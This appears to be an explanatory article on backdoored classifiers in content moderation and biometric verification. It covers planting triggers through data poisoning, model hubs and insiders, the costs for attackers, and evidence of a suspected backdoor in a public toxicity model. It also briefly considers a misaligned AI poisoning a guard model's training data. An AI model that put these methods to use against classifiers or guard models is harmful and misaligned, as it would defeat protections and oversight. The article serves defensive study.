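# Backdoored classifiers in content moderation and authentication

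## What is a backdoored classifier, and how does it differ from one that is merely fooled?

A classifier is a trained model that assigns an input to a category, usually by computing a score and comparing it with a threshold. Social platforms use classifiers to decide which posts and images to remove or send to a human reviewer. Banks, phone makers and border agencies use closely related models to check a person's claimed identity against their face, voice or fingerprint. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone plants in such a model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which can be a phrase, pattern, object or sound. The model works as its owner expects on all other inputs. A classifier without a backdoor also makes mistakes, and people can trick it, but those are different problems that need different defences.

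### From a post or a face to a decision

A typical moderation classifier reduces a post to one number, z, for each kind of harm. A large positive z means strong evidence of harm, and a large negative z means strong evidence against it. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), converts z to a score between 0 and 1, with z = 0 becoming 0.5. The service's operator picks a threshold, and posts that score above it count as harmful.

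OpenAI, for example, offers developers a free moderation service that returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories (harassment, self-harm, graphic violence and so on), a yes-or-no flag for each category, and one overall flag. In its guide, the company tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic blocking decision. Developers can also set their own cut-off. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *OpenAI moderation guardrail* describes a wrapper that rejects content if OpenAI flags it or if its highest category score exceeds 0.5, and developers can lower that number to block borderline material.

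Verification means deciding whether a sample belongs to one claimed person, rather than identifying whose it is among many people. *A Tale of Two Errors*, an explainer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how a phone does this. At enrolment, the phone stores a mathematical representation of the owner, called a template. At each attempt to unlock it, the phone builds a new template from a fresh sample and opens if the similarity score between the two templates is above a threshold.

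In systems built on neural networks the template is an embedding: a list of numbers, often several hundred of them, into which the network turns a face or voice so that two samples can be compared. A common similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings a and b:

s(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

In a simplified example, each embedding has only two numbers. The owner enrols as (0.6, 0.8). In bad light, the same face produces (0.8, 0.6), which has a similarity of 0.96 to the enrolled embedding. A stranger's face produces (1, 0), which has a similarity of 0.6. A threshold of 0.9 therefore admits the owner and rejects the stranger.

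In moderation, a "positive" is a finding of harm, so a false positive is a harmless post that the classifier flags, and a false negative is a harmful post that it lets through. In verification, a "positive" is a match, so a false positive ("false match" in biometrics) is a stranger whom the system accepts, and a false negative ("false non-match") is an owner whom it rejects. Someone who wants to get a banned post published therefore needs a false negative, while an impostor needs a false positive.

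Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. NIST gives the example of a phone set so that a random person gets in once in 10,000 tries and the owner fails once in 100,000. Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance* reports that NIST's revised guidelines tightened the required false match rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000.

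A moderation model with no backdoor still misses plenty of harmful posts, so one missed post is very weak evidence of sabotage. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives its moderation model's results on text as the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes, across all possible thresholds, what share of the model's flags are correct and what share of harmful posts it catches. A perfect model scores 1. In tests the company ran in September 2024, its model scored 0.950 for sexual content, 0.790 for hate and only 0.637 for threatening harassment.

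### What a backdoor changes

Let f be the clean model and g the backdoored one. Write T(x) for the input x with the trigger added, and y* for the answer the attacker wants, which is "harmless" in moderation and "match" in verification. An ideal backdoor meets two conditions:

- g(x) = f(x) for every ordinary input x
- g(T(x)) = y* for every input x to which the attacker adds the trigger

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) introduced the idea to the literature in *BadNets*, which examined the risks of paying someone else to train a neural network or downloading one already trained. Their best-known example was a road-sign classifier that read stop signs as speed-limit signs whenever they had a particular sticker on them.

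Their formal definition is slightly less strict than the ideal one. The backdoored model only has to reach the accuracy the buyer demands on a validation set, a batch of labelled examples kept out of training. It doesn't have to agree with an honest model on every ordinary input. The wrong answer can also vary from input to input.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) defines a backdoor more generally, as two procedures. One trains the classifier and produces a secret key. The other uses the key to alter any input slightly so that the classifier's answer flips. The trigger need not be a fixed sticker or phrase, because the key can yield a different small change for every input. The paper also requires that no efficient test can tell the backdoored model from one trained honestly, a much stronger condition than passing an accuracy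 check.

Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works. In the terms of Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, clean accuracy measures performance on inputs without the trigger, and attack success rate measures how often the model predicts the target label on inputs with it:

attack success rate = (triggered inputs that receive y*) / (all triggered inputs tested)

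The test should include only inputs whose correct label is not y*, because a harmless post classified as harmless is not evidence that the trigger works. The attack success rate should also be compared with the clean model's error rate on the same inputs. If 1,000 harmful posts carry the trigger and 950 get through, the attack success rate is 95%. If the clean model would have missed 100 of the same posts, the backdoor accounts for 85 percentage points.

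A backdoor doesn't need a success rate near 100% to be useful. In two of their three training regimes for sentiment and hate-speech classifiers, Yan and colleagues stopped training as soon as the backdoor's success rate reached 70%. They reasoned that once a backdoor works well enough, an attacker cares about keeping it hidden.

They planted these backdoors by poisoning, which means putting false or altered examples into a model's training data. The poisoning rate, the share of the training data that the attacker has altered, was 3% or 0.5% in their runs.

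### A toy example, and why testing misses it

Consider a moderation classifier with just two features. The first, h, is 1 for a plainly harmful post and −1 for a plainly harmless one. The second, t, is 1 if the post carries the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. The clean model computes z = 4h and ignores t. The backdoored model computes

z = 4h − 9t

With a threshold of 0.5, the backdoored model gives these results:

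| Post | z | Score after the sigmoid | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, no trigger | −4 | 1.8% | publish |
| Harmful, no trigger | 4 | 98.2% | remove |
| Harmful, with trigger | −5 | 0.7% | publish |
| Harmless, with trigger | −13 | under 0.001% | publish |

The trigger doesn't make the post any less harmful, and the evidence of harm still adds 4, but the trigger outweighs it. A stricter threshold doesn't help here because, to catch the triggered post, the platform would have to remove everything that scores 0.7% or more, including every harmless post.

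Now suppose the platform tests the model on 10,000 held-out posts, none of which carries the trigger. Then t = 0 for every post, the term −9t is zero, and the backdoored model produces exactly the same scores as the clean one. Accuracy, false positives and false negatives all match, so no statistical analysis of those scores can reveal the backdoor.

A test set is unlikely to contain the trigger by chance. If one ordinary post in a million contains it, a test set of 10,000 posts has about a 1% chance of including one. Even then, the decision would change only if the post were harmful, and the one extra error would lower accuracy by 0.01 percentage points. A real moderation model already makes ordinary misses, so reviewers would have little reason to investigate one more.

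Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a bank that outsources the training of a loan classifier. The bank can easily check accuracy on held-out applications, but these checks miss odd behaviour on inputs that are rare in the data. A dishonest supplier could therefore sell customers a "profile-cleaning" service, in which changing a few insignificant digits of the requested amount makes the classifier approve the loan.

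In a real network, unlike in z = 4h − 9t, the same weights must both classify ordinary inputs and detect the trigger, so adding the backdoor can slightly affect how the network classifies clean inputs. In experiments on handwritten digits by Gu and colleagues, the backdoored networks' error rate on clean images was at most 0.17% higher than the honest network's, and in some cases slightly lower. The attacks that turned one chosen digit into another failed on at most 0.09% of triggered images.

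The backdoored road-sign classifiers also looked fine on average. An honestly trained network got 90.0% of clean signs right and three backdoored versions got between 87.1% and 90.2%, but all three misread more than 90% of triggered stop signs. In one of the three, however, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A buyer could have noticed that drop by comparing results class by class with an honestly trained network, but a buyer who has outsourced the training usually doesn't have one.

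### Fooling an honest model

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model misclassifies it. The attacker searches an untampered model for a weakness left by ordinary training, whereas a backdoor attacker creates the weakness first and uses it later.

Gu and colleagues mention an earlier attack in which researchers computed sticker patterns that made an untampered network misread a stop sign. The stickers had to look a certain way to exploit flaws the network already had. With a backdoor, the attacker can choose almost any sticker, including one that looks innocent, because the network has learned to react to it.

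The two attacks also require different access. NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, states that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training data and test data. NIST adds that an attacker can also plant a backdoor by controlling the training code, particularly when the model's owner outsources training. An adversarial example requires control of only the test input. It is possible with either black-box access, where the attacker can only query the model, or white-box access, where the attacker can also read its weights.

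In principle, you can tell a backdoor from an adversarial example by giving the suspicious input to a clean copy of the model. In the toy example, the clean copy puts no weight on t, so the triggered post scores 98.2% and is removed. An adversarial example made against the clean copy would still fool it. In practice, a clean copy rarely exists. The two differ in how the model came to have the weakness, and the inputs alone may not show that. A trigger works on many inputs, but some adversarial changes do too. Researchers have found universal perturbations, single patterns that fool clean networks on many different images and even across different network designs. Goldwasser and colleagues also point out that a backdoored input can itself be viewed as an adversarial example for the backdoored model.

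Gu and colleagues expected backdoors to remain a threat even if someone solved the problem of adversarial examples, because it is normal for a network to pick out one property of an input and treat it specially.

### Fooling the camera

In a presentation attack, someone presents something to the sensor in order to pass as another person or to avoid recognition. NIST gives the example of a mould of another person's fingerprint, and a printed photo held up to a face scanner also counts. The comparison may still be working properly. A good photo of the owner looks like the owner, so its embedding is close to the enrolled one and the similarity score is correctly high. The system's error is accepting a photo as a live person.

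With a backdoor in the embedding network, the likeness is missing. Go back to the stranger at (1, 0), whose similarity to the owner was 0.6. If a trigger shifts the stranger's embedding to (0.65, 0.76), the similarity rises to almost 1 and the door opens, although the stranger looks no more like the owner than before. (In the most ambitious version, universal impersonation, one attacker can pass as any enrolled person.)

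Biometric systems use a separate check, called presentation attack detection, to catch fake samples. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that certifies login technology, includes test procedures for this check in its *Biometrics Requirements v4.0* (2024), alongside the formulas for false acceptance and false rejection. A detector that looks for paper, screens and masks could well let a backdoor attacker through, because the attacker may be a live person with a real face and one unusual accessory.

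In a related method, called an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds the system a digital image or video directly. Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reports that the newest version of NIST's identity guidelines adds requirements for detecting these attacks. An attacker can use injection to deliver a stolen video to a model without a backdoor or a trigger to a backdoored one, so an operator who finds an injected image still doesn't know whether the model has a backdoor.

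### Poisoning without a backdoor

Backdoors and data poisoning are distinct, though people often use the terms interchangeably because poisoning is the usual way to plant a backdoor. An attacker who controls the training process can plant one by setting the model's weights directly, with no poisoned data, and many poisoning attacks create no backdoor.

What NIST calls an availability attack aims to disrupt a system for its users, for example by poisoning the training data until the model performs badly. Targeted poisoning aims at a few particular inputs, such as one image, and needs no trigger at test time. A backdoor applies to any input to which the attacker later adds the trigger, including posts written after the model was trained.

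Damage to general accuracy is much easier to spot. Gu and colleagues discuss an earlier attack on collaborative training, where many users contribute data to a shared model. By poisoning 10% of the data, the attacker could make the model misclassify a chosen category 99% of the time. Because the attack affects ordinary members of the category, a validation set would show the poor performance, and the owner would probably never deploy the model. The attack is like changing 4h to −4h in the toy example. Harmful posts then score 1.8%, which the first round of testing would reveal.

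### A "backdoor" in an untouched model

*Everyone's a little bit racist* (Cerreta and Costa, 2026) uses "backdoor" in yet another sense, in what it calls Backdoor-as-a-Service. Cerreta and Costa took an image classifier that sorts pictures into "normal" and "not safe for work" and left its training data and weights unchanged. They then ran an automated search for an overlay that, when placed on photos of faces, pushed the classification of one demographic group towards "normal" and the other towards "not safe for work". Reading the two answers as group labels turned the filter into a crude demographic classifier.

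The best overlay correctly sorted faces labelled black or white 86% of the time, on a balanced set where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was around 65% for gender and for whether a person was over 25. Each search took about five hours on a single consumer graphics card and up to about 26 million queries, which a commercial service with rate limits might well detect. The paper describes the method as fully black-box, but that claim deserves some caution because the search relies on saliency maps from a technique that ordinarily uses a model's gradients, which a plain query interface doesn't return.

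The result shows how much a narrow classifier picks up beyond its task, but the attack isn't a backdoor under the definition above, because g and f are the same model and nobody has planted anything. Cerreta and Costa acknowledge that their tool doesn't implant a backdoor in the conventional sense, and they compare it with adversarial reprogramming, an older technique that makes a trained network perform a different task by altering its inputs. Their attacker also has a different aim, which is to sort faces with the filter rather than get a banned image past it. A platform that verified every training example and every weight would still be exposed, because the attack uses what the honestly trained model has already learned.

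## Who could plant a backdoor in a moderation or authentication service, and when would it be worth the trouble?

To plant a backdoor, an attacker needs some influence over the model before it goes into service, or over a later update. Data suppliers, labellers, contractors, publishers on public model libraries, employees and even ordinary users can all have that influence, though in very different amounts. Cui, Yuan and colleagues, who study how to evaluate backdoors in text classifiers, criticise earlier work for neglecting the difference between releasing a poisoned dataset and releasing a poisoned model. An attacker who releases a dataset can't control how the victim trains on it, and one who releases a model can't control what the victim does with it afterwards.

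### Routes of access

A data supplier provides labelled examples, such as posts marked "harmful" or "harmless", or photos of faces marked with each person's identity. The supplier controls the examples and labels in its own batch but nothing else about the training. To plant a backdoor, it has to know what the classifier is for, and its examples have to survive the customer's cleaning and removal of duplicates. A labeller working through a queue of posts controls less, because someone else chose the posts. Wrong labels scattered over ordinary posts only make the model slightly worse. For a backdoor, the mislabelled posts need a feature in common, so a dishonest labeller would usually need an accomplice whose posts end up in the queue.

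Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, found that a few dozen mislabelled examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a classifier, however large the training set was. If that holds generally, spot checks get weaker as datasets grow. Suppose that k of N examples are bad and a reviewer reads n of them at random. The chance that the reviewer sees at least one bad example is about

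1 − (1 − k/N)^n

If 50 examples are bad and a reviewer reads 1,000 at random, the chance of seeing at least one bad example is 39% in a dataset of 100,000 and 5% in a dataset of a million. The reviewer also has to recognise the bad label as malicious, which is difficult because honest labellers often make mistakes and disagree. A record of who supplied each example helps more, because a reviewer who finds one suspicious example can then check the rest from the same supplier.

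A contractor that trains the whole model has far more control. It chooses the data, runs the training code and delivers the weights, so it can try out a backdoor as often as it likes before the customer sees anything. It mainly needs to know how the customer will test the model. Few customers who outsource the work have an independently trained model to compare with the delivered one, so the contractor's bigger worry is being blamed if the backdoor is found. The delivered file is lasting evidence, and the contract records who made it. A firm with many customers would be risking its whole business, so a single dishonest employee seems a more plausible culprit than the firm.

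A publisher on a model hub could upload a backdoored model for anyone to download. Hugging Face, the best-known hub, held more than 800,000 models by 2024. The publisher controls the weights and the description, but doesn't choose who downloads the model and often can't tell which websites run it. Some users will retrain it on their own data, which may weaken the backdoor. The publisher therefore has to guess how the model will be used and make it attractive enough that people choose it over models without a backdoor. Anyone can inspect the upload, including researchers who scan popular models for backdoors, but copies already downloaded can stay in use after the backdoor is found.

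An attacker may not need a good reputation if they can act through someone else's account. *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that in December 2023 the security firm Lasso Security found exposed access tokens, which work like passwords for programs. The tokens gave access to more than 600 Hugging Face accounts, including those of Google, Meta and Microsoft. The article also describes researchers who built a malicious model that let them imitate Hugging Face's file-conversion bot, and who could then have replaced other users' models. A platform that downloads only from well-known publishers still relies on those publishers to keep their accounts secure.

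An insider's control over the model depends on their job. A data engineer can add training examples, a machine-learning engineer can change how the model is trained, and whoever runs the service can swap one model file for another. Insiders also learn at work how colleagues test the model and how often anyone reads the training data. But few people have this access, and logs may record what each of them did, so there are few suspects if a backdoor is discovered.

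An insider often has simpler options, such as exempting an account from moderation or approving a fraudulent application by hand. Bowers and colleagues suggest that someone might still poison the training data rather than write an exception into the software around the classifier, because bad labels are subtle and a company may have no standard procedure for reviewing them. A backdoor can also keep working after the employee has left, and an accomplice outside the company can use it. The insiders Bowers and colleagues consider include a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, with the ability to change the classifier's training data.

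Finally, many services learn from their users. A platform may retrain on reported posts, successful appeals, or tricks that recently got past the filter. Users control what they submit, but they usually can't choose its label or see the rest of the training data. An attacker also has to know or guess which submissions the service selects and when an updated model goes live. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) showed in a simulated pipeline that outsiders could plant a backdoor in a guard model (a classifier that screens what goes into or comes out of an AI system) through its retraining on newly discovered attacks. The simulation didn't include a live company's staff or abuse monitoring. Many similar reports, whether from one account or a group of new ones, could attract attention before the next update.

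### Why not just change the spelling or layout?

Someone with no inside access can alter a post so that people still understand it but the classifier misclassifies it. This technique is old and works very well against current systems. In *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026) hid harmful messages inside harmless text by changing its visual layout. They tested thirteen commercial and openly available moderation systems. People recognised the harmful content over 86% of the time, while the systems detected it less than 1% of the time. The attacker needed only an ordinary user's access and three queries to the detector.

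*Evading Toxicity Detection with ASCII-art* (Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi, 2025) reported a 100% success rate for another form of spatially arranged text, against both large language models and dedicated moderation tools. These tests covered automated detectors, but a real platform also has users who report posts and human moderators, and a strangely arranged post may look suspicious to them. The same people can see and report a post containing a backdoor trigger once it's online, so user reports don't make the backdoor any more attractive.

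The difference is mostly one of fixed and repeated costs. Let F be the cost of getting access and planting the backdoor, e the cost of getting one item through by ordinary evasion, and b the cost of doing so with the trigger. Suppose also that each use has a probability q of exposing the trigger, after which the service blocks it. The attacker then gets 1/q uses on average, and the backdoor pays for itself if

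(e − b) / q > F

Take a spammer for whom planting a backdoor would take 200 hours and save two minutes per post. The spammer would need 6,000 posts to break even. If one use in 1,000 exposes the trigger, the backdoor saves about 33 hours on average before the platform blocks it, and the spammer has wasted most of the effort. Now suppose that each success by ordinary means takes eight hours, as it might against a well-defended target. The backdoor breaks even after only 25 uses. (These numbers are invented, and the formula leaves out the chance that the planting fails and the penalty for getting caught. An evader might lose an account, whereas an insider or a contractor might go to prison.)

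A backdoor also has advantages that aren't in the formula. The message can stay readable apart from the trigger, and the attacker doesn't have to find a new disguise for each post. An attacker who has a copy of the model can also check that the trigger works before using it on the live service. Yang and colleagues' method instead relies on feedback from the system under attack, which is easy to get on a forum but much harder to get from a bank that locks the account after a few failed logins.

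The attacker can also share or sell a trigger. A buyer needs no access or technical skill and can test the trigger with a single post. Selling it is risky because any buyer can resell it, boast about it or use it carelessly. If the trigger is a fixed phrase or pattern, a platform that learns it can search its stored posts and find every earlier customer. If the attacker instead uses a secret key to make a different small change to each input, the posts would have no such common feature, but the seller would have to share the key or process each customer's posts.

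Ordinary evasion is therefore the obvious choice for spammers, harassers and most small-time fraudsters. Frequent failure does them little harm, they don't need a method that lasts, and they rarely know anyone inside the company. A backdoor suits people whose F is small because they already have access, such as a bribed engineer. It also suits people who expect a great deal from a few successes, which may include a government that wants a reliable way through a filter on one particular day. A criminal group that sells access could also spread F over many customers, for as long as they keep the backdoor secret.

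### Four services

When a small social platform downloads a free model to filter abusive comments, the most likely attacker is the model's publisher, or someone who has taken over the publisher's account. A single backdoored upload gives every site that uses the model the same weakness, and the attacker can look for those sites by posting abusive comments that contain the trigger and seeing which ones stay up.

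An attacker gains little from any one comment that gets through, because readers can report it and the attacker could probably have posted it anyway by changing the layout. The backdoor is more useful if the platform uses the model's score to decide which posts its moderators see. Many platforms send uncertain cases to a person, but the model can score a triggered post as clearly harmless. In the toy example from the previous section, the triggered post scored 0.7%, lower than an ordinary harmless post, so it would be published without review.

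Loan fraud could make it worthwhile to backdoor the identity check at a bank that opens accounts remotely. The bank buys the check from a vendor, whose model compares an applicant's selfie with the photo on an identity document. The bank sees the result and perhaps some published error rates, but usually not the weights or the training data. An attacker could work for the vendor, supply its training photos, or publish a face-recognition network that the vendor builds on. A backdoor planted in any of these ways could reach all of the vendor's customers. Someone with stolen identity documents could then apply in many names and take out a loan in each, and a few successes might repay the cost of planting the backdoor.

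The bank has one good protection that a moderation system lacks, because the fraud leaves a picture. Once a loan goes unpaid, an investigator can compare the selfie with the document. Two faces that match only because of a trigger may look nothing alike to a person, and the same odd accessory in several files would be hard to miss. The attacker would also leave a photo of a real face, unless they fed the system a synthetic image in place of the camera's. A convincing deepfake of the victim or a skilfully altered document needs no access to the vendor and doesn't leave such an obvious mismatch, so those methods are probably more practical for most fraudsters. The backdoor appeals more to a group that already has someone inside the vendor and can take a lot of money before the first investigation.

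A telephone voice login service stores an embedding of each customer's voice and compares it with the caller's. The main alternative to a backdoor here is voice cloning, which requires a recording of the victim. A recording is easy to get if the victim speaks in public or posts videos, but collecting them for ten thousand account holders whose voices the fraudster has never heard would be tedious. With a backdoor that lets one caller pass as any customer, the effort wouldn't rise with the number of victims.

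An investigator would also have a harder time here than with the identity check. Most people can see that two photos show different faces, but a stranger's voice over a poor phone line is harder to judge, and the service may have kept only the embedding and not the recording. But passing the voice check achieves little by itself if the caller also needs an account number, a registered phone and a second confirmation for large transfers.

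An AI company's guard model may block answers that someone could use to cause serious harm. The constitutional classifiers in Bowers and colleagues' study, for example, use a written list of rules to flag forbidden requests, such as requests for help with biological weapons. An attacker who wants such help doesn't need to use the backdoor thousands of times, because one full set of answers could be enough. Even a large F may then be acceptable, especially to a state or a well-funded group.

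The usual alternative to a backdoor is a jailbreak, a prompt worded to get past the safeguards. Companies look for jailbreaks and train against them, so a working one may not last. Bowers and colleagues point out that red-teamers, whom companies pay to search for jailbreaks before release, have no obvious way to find a trigger that only the attacker knows. Company staff could still catch the misuse by reading conversations, as long as they don't use the guard model's flags to choose which ones to read. The insider and retraining routes are both open here, so this is the scenario where a backdoor looks most worth the trouble. The attacker still has to get useful answers from the AI system behind the guard, which may refuse even when the guard flags nothing.

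### Has anyone done it?

As of October 2026, no one has been publicly confirmed to have used a planted backdoor to get past a live moderation or authentication service. The closest thing to a confirmed case is a report about a public model.

A researcher wrote on Hugging Face's forum that they had run a detection algorithm over text classifiers on the hub and found two that probably contained backdoors. One was *bert-toxic-comment-classification* (2023), uploaded by JungleLee, which flags abusive comments. The researcher reported that almost any toxic comment could get past it if the text had certain linguistic patterns. Other models still classified the same comments correctly.

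The exact date of the post is unclear, but it can't be earlier than March 2023, when JungleLee uploaded the model. The forum appears to number its threads in order, and the post is thread 51036. Thread 86086 opened on 10 May 2024, according to a dataset of forum threads hosted by Hugging Face, so the post must be older than that.

The trick's failure on other models is real evidence of a backdoor. The comparison resembles the clean-copy test from the previous section, but a true clean copy would share the suspect model's data and training except for the poison, and the other models on the hub didn't. The researcher acknowledged that the test comments could also be adversarial examples that happen not to transfer between models. An honest developer might have used training data in which those patterns appeared mostly in harmless text, and the model could have learned the shortcut by accident.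 The other suspicious classifier in the report judged film reviews, and it's hard to see what an attacker would gain from controlling it.

A wider scan strengthened the suspicion. Researchers examined 49 text models on Hugging Face, all with more than 100 downloads a month, and their detector flagged three. Two behaved almost normally in follow-up tests. The third, a toxicity classifier that was very probably the one already under suspicion, misclassified 96% of the test inputs that carried one type of suspected trigger. It had over 190,000 downloads in the month before the researchers' count in April 2024. The researchers still described the backdoor as a hypothesis. Hugging Face thanked them for the findings and suggested that they discuss the model on the forum, but did not confirm the backdoor.

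Confirming that the weakness was planted would require an admission from the publisher, a copy of the poisoned training data, or at least a faithful retraining on the stated data that failed to reproduce the behaviour. None of these is public. There is no evidence that JungleLee planted anything, or that anyone used the weakness to get abuse past moderation on a real website. The download count doesn't show how many sites were exposed, because one automated system can download the same model many times.

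The model was still online in February 2025, and JungleLee's file list showed Hugging Face's "Safe" label beside its files. The label could easily mislead a buyer, because the hub's scans look for malicious code, and a classifier with a backdoor in its decisions can consist entirely of harmless code and ordinary-looking numbers.

Malicious code is a much better documented problem on model hubs. *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*, by the security company JFrog, uses "backdoor" to mean software that gives an intruder control of the computer on which someone loads a model. JFrog found about 100 models with harmful payloads after removing false positives, according to the technology news site Candid.Technology. One opened a connection that let an outsider issue commands to the user's machine. *Models Are Codes* (2024), which measures this problem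 across model hubs, describes datasets as another way to deliver malicious code.

These cases confirm that people upload hostile files and that hubs don't stop all of them in advance. They don't show that anyone is tampering with classifiers' decisions. If anything, they suggest that an attacker on a hub might not bother with that, because a hostile file can give them control of a company's computer as soon as someone loads the model. That control may let them steal data or replace the classifier anyway. A decision backdoor helps the attacker only if somebody deploys the model somewhere useful to them and they find out where.

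Backdoor-like behaviour can also arise by accident. The project behind *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, listed on the software index Ecosyste.ms, reported an unintentional backdoor in a public image dataset and in a released model. Detecting this kind of behaviour reveals a real weakness, but it can't establish who caused it or whether they meant to.

The lack of confirmed attacks is more reassuring for banks than for platforms. A bank investigates individual losses, so if an attacker used a trigger repeatedly, its staff would have many chances to notice that the wrong person had passed the check. On a platform, each triggered post looks like any other post the classifier missed, so a backdoor could be used for a long time without being detected.

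## How do backdoors let harmful posts and images past content moderation?

A backdoored moderation model passes a harmful post that contains the trigger because it has learned to treat the trigger as strong evidence that a post is harmless. The attacker doesn't need an unusual training method. If a few training examples label posts containing the trigger as harmless, the model will learn that association the same way it learns to associate certain insults with abuse.

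### Why a model learns the trigger

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far the model's scores are from the labels. The usual loss for one post is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gives to the post's label. Take the toy classifier from the first section before anyone has tampered with it, and write its score as

z = 4h + wt

with w = 0. An ordinary harmful post scores 98.2%, so its loss is −ln(0.982), or 0.018. Now add a poisoned example, which is a plainly harmful post that carries the trigger and the label "harmless". The model gives that label a probability of only 1.8%, so the loss is 4.02, more than 200 times as much. If a training set of 10,000 posts contains 50 of these examples, they make up half a percent of the data and more than half of the total loss.

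Training could reduce that loss by lowering the weight on h, but the model would do worse on the other 9,950 posts. Lowering w doesn't change the model's predictions on clean posts, because t = 0 for all of them. So training lowers w, and by the time it reaches −9, the loss on each poisoned post is only 0.007 and the model is the backdoored one from the first section.

A real network has to form the feature t itself. This is easy for a rare word, because a text model stores a separate list of numbers for each word or piece of a word, and few ordinary posts contain the rare one. A common word makes a poor trigger. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) point out in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* that it would set off the backdoor in unrelated posts, and that later training on clean data would probably overwrite what the model had learned about it.

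He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, connect backdoors with a much older problem. Models often learn shortcuts that nobody planted. For example, models that judge whether one sentence contradicts another have learned to answer "contradiction" whenever they see a word like "never". A trigger is a shortcut that somebody put there on purpose, so it should leave the same statistical trace, which He and colleagues measure with a z-score (unrelated to the z above):

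z-score = (p̂ − p) / √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the share of all training posts with a given label, p̂ is that share among posts that contain a particular word, and n is the number of posts that contain the word. Suppose half of all posts are labelled harmless. A word that appears in 300 posts, 55% of them labelled harmless, has a z-score of 1.7. A trigger that appears in 300 posts, all labelled harmless, has a z-score of 17.3.

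He and colleagues tested this on a public dataset of offensive tweets. They removed every training post that contained one of the most lopsided words. The filter caught all the poisoned posts when the trigger was a set of rare words or an inserted sentence, and it missed 1.2% when the trigger was a grammatical structure. It discarded at most 3.9% of the clean posts. These results support the shortcut explanation, but the test was easy because the attacker had poisoned 20% of the training data. With only 50 poisoned posts, the z-score in the example above would be about 7, and more of the innocent words would score nearly as high.

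The model doesn't always learn the shortcut that the attacker intended. *Detecting Backdoors in Deep Text Classifiers* (2022) describes a news classifier with a planted two-word phrase that worked 97% of the time. A similar phrase that never appeared in the training data worked 91% of the time, because the model represented its words in nearly the same way. In another test, the poisoned film reviews came from a text generator and all contained one chosen word, but the model probably learned the generator's style instead of the word. New reviews from the same generator fooled the model 93.8% of the time, while the word alone, inserted into ordinary reviews, worked less than 10% of the time.

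### What a human reviewer would notice

People can spot a trigger when they check the training data or when a moderator or user reads the live post. Cui and colleagues used film reviews to measure how four kinds of text trigger change a passage. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, so a large increase suggests odd wording. Similarity compares the meaning of the altered text with that of the original, and a score of 100 means they are identical.

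| Kind of trigger | Change in perplexity | Change in grammar errors | Similarity in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | +413 | +0.74 | 93 |
| An added sentence | −142 | +0.04 | 84 |
| A set grammatical structure | −167 | +0.71 | 66 |
| A changed writing style | +228 | −2.61 | 59 |

Rare words used as triggers barely change the message, but they look like typos. A reader might ignore one, but not a dozen. An added sentence can be fluent, and a moderator who sees it once may only think the writer went off topic.

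Style and grammar triggers are the hardest to locate, because no particular word is out of place. However, the attacker has to rewrite the whole post, and the low similarity scores suggest that much of its meaning can change. A heavily rewritten threat may no longer be the one the attacker wanted to publish. It may also no longer be abusive, in which case the classifier is right to let it through, even if the result is counted as a success for the backdoor. Cui and colleagues criticise earlier work for mostly ignoring this possibility.

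Some triggers are easy for software to detect even though people can't see them. In *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2021) replaced a few letters with near-identical characters from other alphabets, so the comment looks ordinary to a moderator. The classifier has no entry for these characters and converts them to a marker meaning "unknown", which is a very clear signal for it to learn from. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a spelling checker would also detect the substitution.

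Attackers have more ways to hide a trigger in an image than in text, because a pixel can change very slightly and a letter can't. The trigger could be a visible patch, an everyday object in the scene, a faint pattern over the whole picture, or a slight bending of its shapes. A patch may pass for a watermark or sticker, and an everyday object is unlikely to look suspicious. The pattern and the bending can be invisible even to someone looking for them.

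Someone reviewing the training data may miss the trigger but still notice that a viciously abusive post is labelled "harmless". An attacker can avoid this by adding the trigger only to posts that really are harmless, so that every label is correct. Cui and colleagues note that this makes the trigger harder for the model to learn, and the toy example shows why. A harmless post with the trigger already scores 1.8% and has a loss of only 0.018, so training on it changes w very little. Its gradient with respect to w is about 55 times smaller than that of a mislabelled harmful post.

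### The early experiments on text

Kurita and colleagues studied an attacker who publishes a pretrained model, a general-purpose text model that others adapt to their own tasks. The victim downloads the model and fine-tunes it (trains it further) on their own clean data. The backdoor has to survive this fine-tuning.

Kurita and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, which Google released in 2018, to detect toxic tweets in the OffensEval dataset and spam in the Enron email collection. In some runs the attacker had the victim's training data, and in others only a substitute dataset for a similar task. The table shows the results for the strongest of their three methods. Macro F1 is the average of two scores, one for the harmful class and one for the harmless class. Each score combines how many of the model's labels for that class are right with how many of the messages in that class it finds. A perfect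 model scores 100.

| Task and attacker's data | Harmful items with trigger that got through | Macro F1 on clean items |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, no attack | 7.3% | 80.2 |
| Toxicity, victim's data | 100% | 79.3 |
| Toxicity, other online comments | 96.7% | 80.7 |
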